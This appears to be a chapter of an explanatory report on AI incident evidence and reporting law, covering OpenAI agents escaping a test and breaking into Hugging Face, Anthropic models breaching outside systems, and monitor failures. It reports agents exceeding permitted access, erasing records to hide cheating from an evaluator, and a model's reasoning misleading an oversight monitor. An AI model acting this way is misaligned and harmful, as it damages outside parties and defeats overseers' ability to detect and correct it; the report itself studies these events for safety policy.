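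The bias matters only for AI disasters that could cause human extinction or come close to it. A failure that killed 60 people would be catastrophic by California's threshold, but billions of people would survive to record it, so Q would be zero and the factor would be one.

Even for extinction, AI's short history explains the empty record more simply than observer selection does. If no AI system before the 2020s could have destroyed humanity, P was close to zero for almost all of that history, and there was nothing for observer selection to hide. The record would then be weak evidence about more capable systems, whether or not the formula is sound.

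Some philosophers, including Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), deny that there is a bias. The answer depends largely on whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. Suppose that a catastrophe always kills everyone on a planet, and that its probability was either 1% or 50%, with both equally likely at the outset. Out of 1,000 planets of each kind, 990 of the safer ones and 500 of the more dangerous ones would survive. An observer who treats survival as evidence should put the chance of living on a safer planet at 990 ÷ 1,490, or about 66%. An observer who takes survival for granted stays at 50%, because every survivor has a clean record.

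If survival does count as evidence, a record without catastrophes favours lower estimates of the risk, as common sense suggests. But it hardly distinguishes small risks from one another, because almost every planet survives whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%.

Scientists can count craters on the Moon, so they have evidence about asteroids that doesn't depend on human survival. Nobody has an equivalent record of other civilisations' experiences with AI.

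### Whether policy should wait for incidents

If incidents can't show how likely the worst outcomes are, governments must decide how much weight to give expert judgement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for giving forecasts of AI catastrophe very little weight. An insurer can predict car crashes from past crashes, they reason, but human extinction by AI has no comparable past cases. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics, but there is no such theory for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and nobody can check whether they are good at predicting events that almost never happen.

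Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. Restrictions on AI would cost people money and limit their freedom, and they think a democratic government owes those people reasons that don't rest on a contested guess. Recorded harms can provide such reasons because opponents can examine the same cases. A long list of speculative threats can also divert money and attention from people whom AI is already hurting.

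*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) also addresses risks that have not yet caused an incident. It calls a risk speculative if it is uncertain whether the true risk is zero, and argues that governments should fund research to reduce that uncertainty. It also favours measures that would make society more resilient whichever forecast proves right.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply to calls for a high standard of proof. They value evidence, but argue that the available evidence is biased toward harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. Companies also choose what to disclose about their systems. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore tend to neglect the harms that are hardest to study, even if they are no less dangerous. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries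 used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

That history shows that such demands can be a tactic, but not that every speculative danger is real. Tobacco is also an awkward comparison, because smokers were already dying in large numbers and researchers could count them. The argument is stronger on the question of who produces the evidence. If companies hold most of it and have no duty to share it, evidence may be missing only because they haven't disclosed it. Casper and his co-authors therefore want the first AI regulations to generate information, for example by requiring developers to register models, accept outside risk assessments and report incidents.

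The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected against serious harm.

Both camps want more monitoring and research, but they disagree about what governments should do before the results arrive. The answer depends partly on how much a precaution costs. If a rule costs $10 million a year and halves the chance of a disaster that would do $1 billion of damage, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of that disaster is above 2%. If the damage would be $100 billion, a chance above 0.02% is enough.

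Ten years without a disaster would be unsurprising at either rate, so a government can't judge from the record whether the rule is worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the expert forecasts that might settle the question. Their objection is strongest against expensive rules that make sense only if a particular forecast is right, and much weaker against cheap measures or rules meant mainly to gather information.

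An expert's warning is easier to check if it names something that would have to happen first. "AI could cause a pandemic" is hard to test. A more specific claim is that a model can guide a novice through the steps of growing a dangerous virus, and developers can run capability tests on parts of that claim before anyone attempts an attack.

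## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: near misses and legal reporting thresholds

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell wanted the first AI laws to generate information, partly by requiring developers to report incidents. Several such laws now exist, and an incident in July 2026 tested them. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to pursue a goal on their own. The agents escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the test.

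The agents obtained login credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. Nobody was hurt, so this was an incident with limited harm. It was also a near miss, because agents with that much access to another company's systems could have done far more damage.

### Warning signs from May to July

The trouble began two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report it published the same day. On 8 May an agent in a training run needed files from the internet to finish its task, but OpenAI had given it no internet access. It tried to get online anyway and failed. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another on a shared internal system, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately, and more signs of trouble followed.

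| Date | What happened | Who or what detected it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team | The leaders of the July security response remained unaware of the agents' message board |
| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool | On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
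| 4–5 July | Agents' heavy use crashed an internal service that they had taken over | A monitoring system | Staff took the service offline, tightened security and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents used OpenAI's internal credentials in unusual ways | A monitoring tool | OpenAI stopped the tests and, a day later, connected them to Hugging Face |

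Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to make the intrusion public, in a blog post of 16 July that described "tens of thousands of automated actions" (Fortune, 2026). The company had shut the intrusion down by itself, according to the public broadcaster KQED. The day after the post, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The two companies discovered the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

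OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the break-in. The failure came at the next filter, recognition. Staff treated the alerts as computer system faults, which they repaired, and nobody with the authority to stop the tests connected the alerts with what the other team had seen in May. An alert about hacking is also easy to dismiss during a hacking test. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

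### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, give the deadlines as 15 days in general and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law firm O’Melveny puts the maximum penalty for breaking the law at $1 million per violation. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

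- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or someone changing or copying them without permission, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, under the law's narrow definition (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage)
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

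At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the local news site Mission Local.

The first three categories require an injury or a catastrophe, and neither had occurred. The deception category comes closer to applying because it requires no harm. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from an evaluator. But their deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law gives no way to measure that.

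California's legislators chose to leave this gap. According to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly (2025), they addressed opponents' concerns by making several cuts to the bill, including limiting some categories of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. If that is its purpose, the law fell short by not requiring a report of one of the most informative events of its first year.

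A reporting threshold based on realised harm excludes the events that precede it. Suppose one escape in 1,000 injures somebody. After 100 escapes, there is about a 90% chance that nobody has been injured, in which case a state that requires reports only of injuries will have received no mandatory reports. If the first escape to injure anyone is a catastrophe, the first mandatory report will arrive after people have died.

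New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. They shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta find that they use essentially the same definition as California, and that no AI breakout has clearly met it. The shorter deadline would have made no difference to the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI went public one day after it recognised its agents' role.

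Other parts of SB 53 could reveal such events, though not reliably. Large developers must regularly send the state an assessment of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but they write it themselves. Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. Hugging Face could therefore have filed a report, but the incident would have had to meet the same definition.

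OpenAI, which supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it, asked California in August 2026 to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the proposal covers conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That would include the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might not include the takeover of OpenAI's own internal service a week earlier, which was the better warning because there was still time to act on it.

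### Whether the EU's AI Act required a report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents, and to report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
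- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

OpenAI told the AI Office about the intrusion, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the event was reportable, although future events may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it, because none of the harms it lists occurred. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, which favours Herbosch's conclusion, but they are not binding.

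Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers testing, since it exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI, along with Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, about three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

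A company can also report an event that it may not have to. OpenAI filed a serious incident report after its agents filled a dormant German wiki with their own messages. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) could not easily fit this event into the Act's definition. He points to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Its signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so filing one is less risky for a company in doubt.

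Hennis also notes that the code mentions near misses three times, though the Act never does. Signatories must consider them when they identify risks, update their model reports and reassess their safety frameworks. A developer in Europe may therefore have to study its near misses without having to report them.

### The federal definitions of October 2026

Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Trump administration's AI framework still had no standard for public incident reports. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its test models had used government and other systems without permission, a White House task force required AI companies to disclose such events, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force called this a national security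 obligation but named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

A week later, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance that defines what companies should look for. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures their operator has set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A control incident need not cause harm or affect anyone outside the company.

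A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The table shows how these definitions and the two laws apply to the events of 2026. The results would probably be the same under RAISE as under SB 53.

| Event | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May: failed attempt to reach the internet | Not reportable | Not reportable | Probably a near miss |
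| 26 May: internet access without permission | Not reportable | Not reportable | Control incident |
| 5 July: discovery that agents had taken over an internal service | Not reportable | Not reportable | Control incident |
| 11–13 July: break-in at Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to a state official | Disputed | Control incident |

Under the federal definitions, OpenAI would have had a control incident to report more than six weeks before the break-in. But the guidance is voluntary and leaves severity scoring for future work, so a company must decide for itself which uninstructed actions are "significant".

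The guidance deliberately excludes cases where the model is following instructions, so it doesn't count as a control incident when an attacker tricks an agent into causing damage or a user asks a model to help plan an attack. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House task force is looking at a wider range of events, including jailbreaks.

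### Proposals for wider reporting

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, makes seven recommendations. Two of them are to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to models in training, evaluation and internal use. Those two changes alone would have made every event in the table reportable.

GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion was voluntary. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people carried it out over six days at OpenAI. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, because it took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to discover whose agents were responsible. It asks governments to specify what data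 developers must preserve, require developers to plan and complete repairs, and ensure that the rest of the industry learns the lessons. It also proposes trials of "safe harbor" rules, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

It is unclear whether such rules would have prevented the break-in. If OpenAI had reported the events of 26 May within 15 days, regulators would have known by 10 June, a month before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. They might have demanded that OpenAI stop the tests, or they might have done nothing, since OpenAI's own staff had more information and let the tests continue. Other developers had more to gain from an early report, because they could have checked their own test environments for the same behaviour.

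A duty to report also applies only to events that a developer has noticed. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) observes that after the intrusion became public, similar incidents came to light at other companies, which had not discovered them before. Matias and Zhang are more worried about models that anyone can download. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. When a person runs a downloaded model, no large company monitors the logs, and laws aimed at large developers don't apply to that person.

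### The case against broad reporting

In a 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, accepts that near misses can matter for safety but opposes treating all of them as formal incidents. It argues that reporting rules should define their scope clearly and that voluntary channels are generally better for less serious events.

Volume is one reason. After the intrusion, OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs. If one run in 1,000 contained a minor breach of the rules, every million runs would produce 1,000 reports, and a small government office could easily overlook the important one. The boundaries are also vague, so companies will differ over which risks were "reasonably foreseeable". As with NHTSA's crash data, a company that looks carefully will report more than a careless rival.

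Another reason is liability, which already keeps companies from sharing incidents voluntarily. Hoefer notes that a more candid report is more useful both to other developers and to anyone building a case against the company. Safe harbor rules would make companies more willing to write candid reports, but overly generous rules could leave the victims of a careless company without compensation.

An accurate account of how agents got past a control can also help attackers get past it. SB 53 reduces this risk by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. But the exemption also keeps outside researchers from studying the reports, and other companies learn from them only if the state passes on the lessons.

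These objections are good reasons to limit what companies must report and who may read it, but weaker reasons to keep near-miss reporting voluntary, given how companies have used their discretion. Fischer and Presta describe two examples. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website for health statistics, OpenAI waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

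A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring prompt reports of escapes and break-ins and accepting summaries or voluntary reports of the rest. Wei and Heim used nine case studies of safety-critical industries to examine how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together.

### Estimating accidents from near misses

Besides treating near misses as warnings, a regulator that knows how close each near miss came to disaster can estimate the rate of disasters that have never happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A precursor is an event that takes a nuclear plant part of the way toward core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to fail.

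Plant operators must report certain faults and shutdowns. For each serious one, the commission's analysts estimate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that core damage would have followed, given what had already gone wrong. The programme counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

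Suppose that a plant loses its outside power supply. Core damage will follow only if the first backup generator fails (1 in 50), the second then fails as well (1 in 20), and the crew can't restore power in time (1 in 100). The conditional probability is:

**1/50 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000**

If the first generator had already broken down when the power failed, only the other two steps would remain before core damage. The conditional probability would then be 1/20 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,000. Both events ended safely, but the second was 50 times more likely to lead to core damage.

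To estimate the accident rate, analysts can add up the conditional probabilities c₁, c₂ and so on for all the precursors, and divide by the total time that the reactors were running:

**estimated rate = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) ÷ reactor-years**

The table uses invented figures for 100 reactors that each run for ten years, or 1,000 reactor-years, without any core damage.

| Precursor | Events | Conditional probability | Contribution |
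|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Emergency pump broken for several weeks | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 |
| Loss of outside power with one generator already broken | 4 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.002 |
| Total | 124 | | 0.005 |

Dividing 0.005 by 1,000 gives a rate of five in a million per reactor-year, or one core damage accident in 200,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, the record of 1,000 reactor-years without an accident would alone be compatible with a rate as high as three in 1,000 per reactor-year, which is 600 times the precursor estimate.

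The method also corrects a fault of raw counts. The four events in the third row are about 3% of the precursors but account for 40% of the estimated risk. A regulator who only counted events would pay most attention to ordinary power failures.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Nothing had leaked through the hole and nobody was hurt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later put the conditional probability of core damage at about six in 1,000, which made the event one of the most serious accident precursors on record.

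The estimate depends on the accuracy of the accident model. If crews fail to restore power one time in 10 instead of one in 100, the first and third rows become ten times as large and the total rises from 0.005 to 0.032. The total also leaves out accidents that follow a path missing from the model. Missing reports make the estimate too low as well, so the method needs mandatory near-miss reporting, which AI laws lack.

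### Why AI has no comparable estimate

To calculate a similar figure for the Hugging Face intrusion, an analyst would need the probability that it would have ended in catastrophe, given how far the agents had got. Estimating that would require knowing which other systems the agents could have entered, why they might have damaged those systems and who could have stopped them. Nobody has measured that probability.

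Nuclear engineers have decades of data on pumps, valves and generators, and many reactors share similar designs, but AI developers replace their models within months. A model's behavior also depends on its setting. OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during hacking tests, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A near miss in a laboratory therefore can't be converted directly into a rate for the public product.

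The safeguards also fail differently, because generators break down by accident, while the agents in July combined several weaknesses and shared what they learned. Suppose a system has three safeguards and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a million. But if an agent clever enough to pass the first safeguard has an even chance of passing each of the others, all three fail one time in 400. The second probability is 2,500 times the first, and the analyst would have little evidence for choosing between them.

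A near miss can reveal causes even without a number. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the intrusion came from those 198. Agents with apparently impossible tasks had kept trying, and some had turned to other companies' systems. The agent of 8 May also had an impossible task and looked for a way out. Properly investigating that minor failure could have revealed one of the main causes of the July break-in.

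According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies routinely log cases in which AI agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones. Such a log could eventually provide some of the data needed for an accident model.

### Texas City and misleading minor events

Minor events don't always share their causes with catastrophes. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a processing unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

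The refinery's injury rate the year before had been the lowest in its history, and BP's managers had treated it as evidence of safety. But the rate mostly reflected slips, falls and other accidents to individual workers, which better footwear and handrails can reduce without making an overfilled tower any less likely. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had received more relevant warnings. The same stack had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade, and the tower's liquid level had often been too high during earlier restarts.

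The lesson for AI is to choose near misses that could develop into the disaster in question. Agents' escapes from test environments are plausible precursors of a serious loss of control. A count of chatbots' factual errors is more like a count of slips and falls, and a company could halve it without making an escape any less likely. Even a complete record of escapes would offer little evidence about the risk from biological weapons, because a model that helped someone build one would be following its user's instructions.

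## Anthropic's 2026 search of its own transcripts for unreported incidents

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar events. This was active surveillance, since no victim had reported such an event.

### The first search and the batch it missed

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations without permission, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). The company stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the search, identified the three incidents on the second and sent notifications on the fifth. It reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

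In each test, the model had to find secret information hidden on a fictional company's computers. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure everything the model could do. The table includes a fourth incident, which the company found later.

| Model | What happened | Runs |
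|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and copied and deleted user data | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious program that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | 1 |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped after recognising that the company was real | 1 |
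| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Got into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | 1 |

Before July, Anthropic mostly relied on automated reviews of a sample of test transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A transcript is the record of what a model read, wrote and did during a run. Sampling works poorly for events this rare. Three of the four incidents each happened in a single run, so a review of a random 10% of transcripts would have had a 90% chance of missing any given one.

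The July search was incomplete too. To publish quickly, Anthropic relied on an AI agent, which missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while gathering material for a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained the fourth incident, which dated from January and was the oldest of the four.

### Screening 481 million transcripts in two stages

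Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

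Doctors screen for some diseases in the same way, giving everyone a cheap test and then giving a better one to those who test positive. Screening in two stages saves money. If a close review cost 10 cents per transcript (an invented figure), reviewing all 481 million would cost $48 million, while reviewing only the flagged ones would cost less than $1 million.

The drawback is that a case has to pass both stages. If the first stage flags 95% of true incidents and the reviewer recognises 80% of those, the search finds 76%. Improving the second stage can't recover a case that the first has discarded. The second stage also can't flag everything that looks slightly odd. If Claude wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, people would have about 9,200 false alarms to check. A stricter standard would reduce that number but miss more true incidents.

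The first stage would probably have discarded any harm that left no trace of internet access, such as damage confined to Anthropic's own systems. It might also have discarded dangerous advice about biology if the advice contained no web address. The result is therefore evidence about models that got onto the internet, but hardly any about other threats.

Anthropic also could not search transcripts it didn't have. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's count of four does not include this incident.

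### Why the capture–recapture estimate is weak

The two searches seem to allow an estimate of how many incidents remain hidden. The first found three, the second found four, and three were in both. The capture–recapture formula gives:

**N = 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4**

That would mean Anthropic had found every incident, but the formula always gives this result when the second search finds everything the first did. The overlap then equals the first count, so the two cancel out and leave only the second count. If the second search had found 40 incidents, including the original three, the estimate would have been 40.

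The searches weren't independent either, because both relied on Anthropic's own models to recognise incidents. If there were really eight incidents and Claude mistook four of them for harmless exercises, the searches could still have found three and four incidents, and the formula would still have given a total of four.

Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it ran the wider search, so finding them again was partly a test of the search. The result is only mildly reassuring, because a search that catches 70% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time, and one that catches half would do so about 6% of the time. Unknown incidents are also likely to be harder to recognise than the four already known.

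A more independent list would have to come from someone other than Anthropic. Irregular, the company that built all four tests, told Axios that it was conducting its own investigation (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The victims could also have supplied a list, but the two that Anthropic reached in July had detected nothing, so they would have had no incidents to report.

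### How a model's reasoning misled a monitor

Anthropic has evidence that one of its models can fail to detect another's misconduct. It tested an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after a run, on the first three incidents. The monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed that model's incident, the one that worries Anthropic most.

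Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. It would have caught the other two incidents, but it would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model hadn't noticed and described the harm.

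Mythos 5 seems to have misled itself in a similar way. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. A reviewer that reads a long transcript from the beginning may adopt the same mistaken assumption, so showing it some of the evidence out of context may help.

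Other safeguards did better. The filters that stop Anthropic's customers from using Claude for hacking would have blocked all three incidents, but they flag so much in a hacking test that the company doesn't use them there. A filter from its coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that attack looked like a normal exercise. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but the company built them in response to these incidents, so this is weaker evidence that they would catch other kinds of incident.

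The wider search found the Mythos 5 incident, so the persuasive reasoning in that incident did not mislead the search's reviewer. The reviewer might still have judged an unknown incident harmless if its reasoning was equally persuasive.

### Rare triggers and rare responses

Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models' behaviour had not revealed misalignment this severe. None had included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real. When the company built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 simulated runs.

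Anthropic also gave the models ordinary programming tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking the boundary of their test environment. The table shows the results for six of the eight models it tested.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to get out during programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
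| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

These are high rates for behaviour that had appeared in only six of the 141,006 runs in the first search, or about one in 23,500. The explanation is that the overall rate combines two probabilities:

**chance of harm per run = chance of the trigger × chance of harm once the trigger occurs**

Here the trigger is a set of unusual conditions, such as an impossible task combined with an open internet connection. With invented figures, a rare trigger and a rare response can produce the same overall rate:

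| | Chance of the trigger | Chance of harm once triggered | Harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger | 1 in 20,000 | 80% | 1 in 25,000 |
| Rare response | Present in every run | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

A developer that tried either model in 10,000 ordinary runs would have about a 67% chance of seeing no harm. If the developer thought to recreate the first model's trigger, two runs would have a 96% chance of exposing that model. The second model has no special trigger, so by the rule of three, the developer would need about 75,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing its bad behaviour at least once.

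The two models also pose different future risks. If a customer's software happened to create the trigger in every run, the first model's rate of harm would rise from one in 25,000 to 80% without any change to the model. A low rate in past records is reassuring only if conditions stay the same.

Mythos 5 looks much more like the first model, although the 82% probably overstates how badly it would behave in practice. An AI auditor ran the simulated exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, its reasoning also correctly described either the whole environment or the people in it as fake.

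Replays of the original incident suggest that this belief affected what Mythos 5 did. Hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might be, but had no significant effect on its actions. When the researchers inserted a plain statement that it had reached the public internet, it never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

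The research model's good behaviour in the original transcript may have been unusual. In July Anthropic noted that this model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own, and suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. The researchers later replayed the transcript from the point where the model recognised a real company, and it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. It might have stopped later in others, but the original run made the model look safer than it was.

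Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September, after weeks of experiments, it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless about harm. Anyone who added the incidents to a threat list in July might have classified them as faulty test equipment.

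### Months before anyone noticed

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further events, which the company considered much less severe. In one, it had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a tip from an invented witness. Its instructions prohibited purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

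ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

| | Happened | Anthropic found it | Anthropic made it public |
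|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 incident | January | August | 9 September |
| First three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

The police learned of the tip on 7 October and called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 83 days between the tip and the public announcement, so a stricter reporting deadline could have shortened only the last 11. Finding such incidents is also expensive, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and few other developers could run a search this large.

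The delay also shows that what a search finds depends on how it defines a case. Anthropic had published the results of its wider search 19 days before it found the tip. That search covered only incidents at least as serious as a break-in, so it left out a tip sent through a form that anyone may fill in. The other October disclosures were similar. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which processed none of them, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

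### Where known cases come from

Public records of this kind of misconduct depend heavily on what developers choose to publish. For example, the OECD monitor's entry on the first three incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, the day after Anthropic described its new security measures. The incidents had happened between April and July.

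METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a more specialised list of cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It had 44 entries in mid-2026, from these sources:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards, which describe each new model's testing and behaviour | 21 |
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

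Every entry therefore came from METR's tests or from a developer, and none from a victim or a journalist. Most of the 24 published cases probably occurred during real use, but outsiders know about them because the developers looked for them and reported what they found. Almost half the list comes from Anthropic's documents, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more than its rivals.

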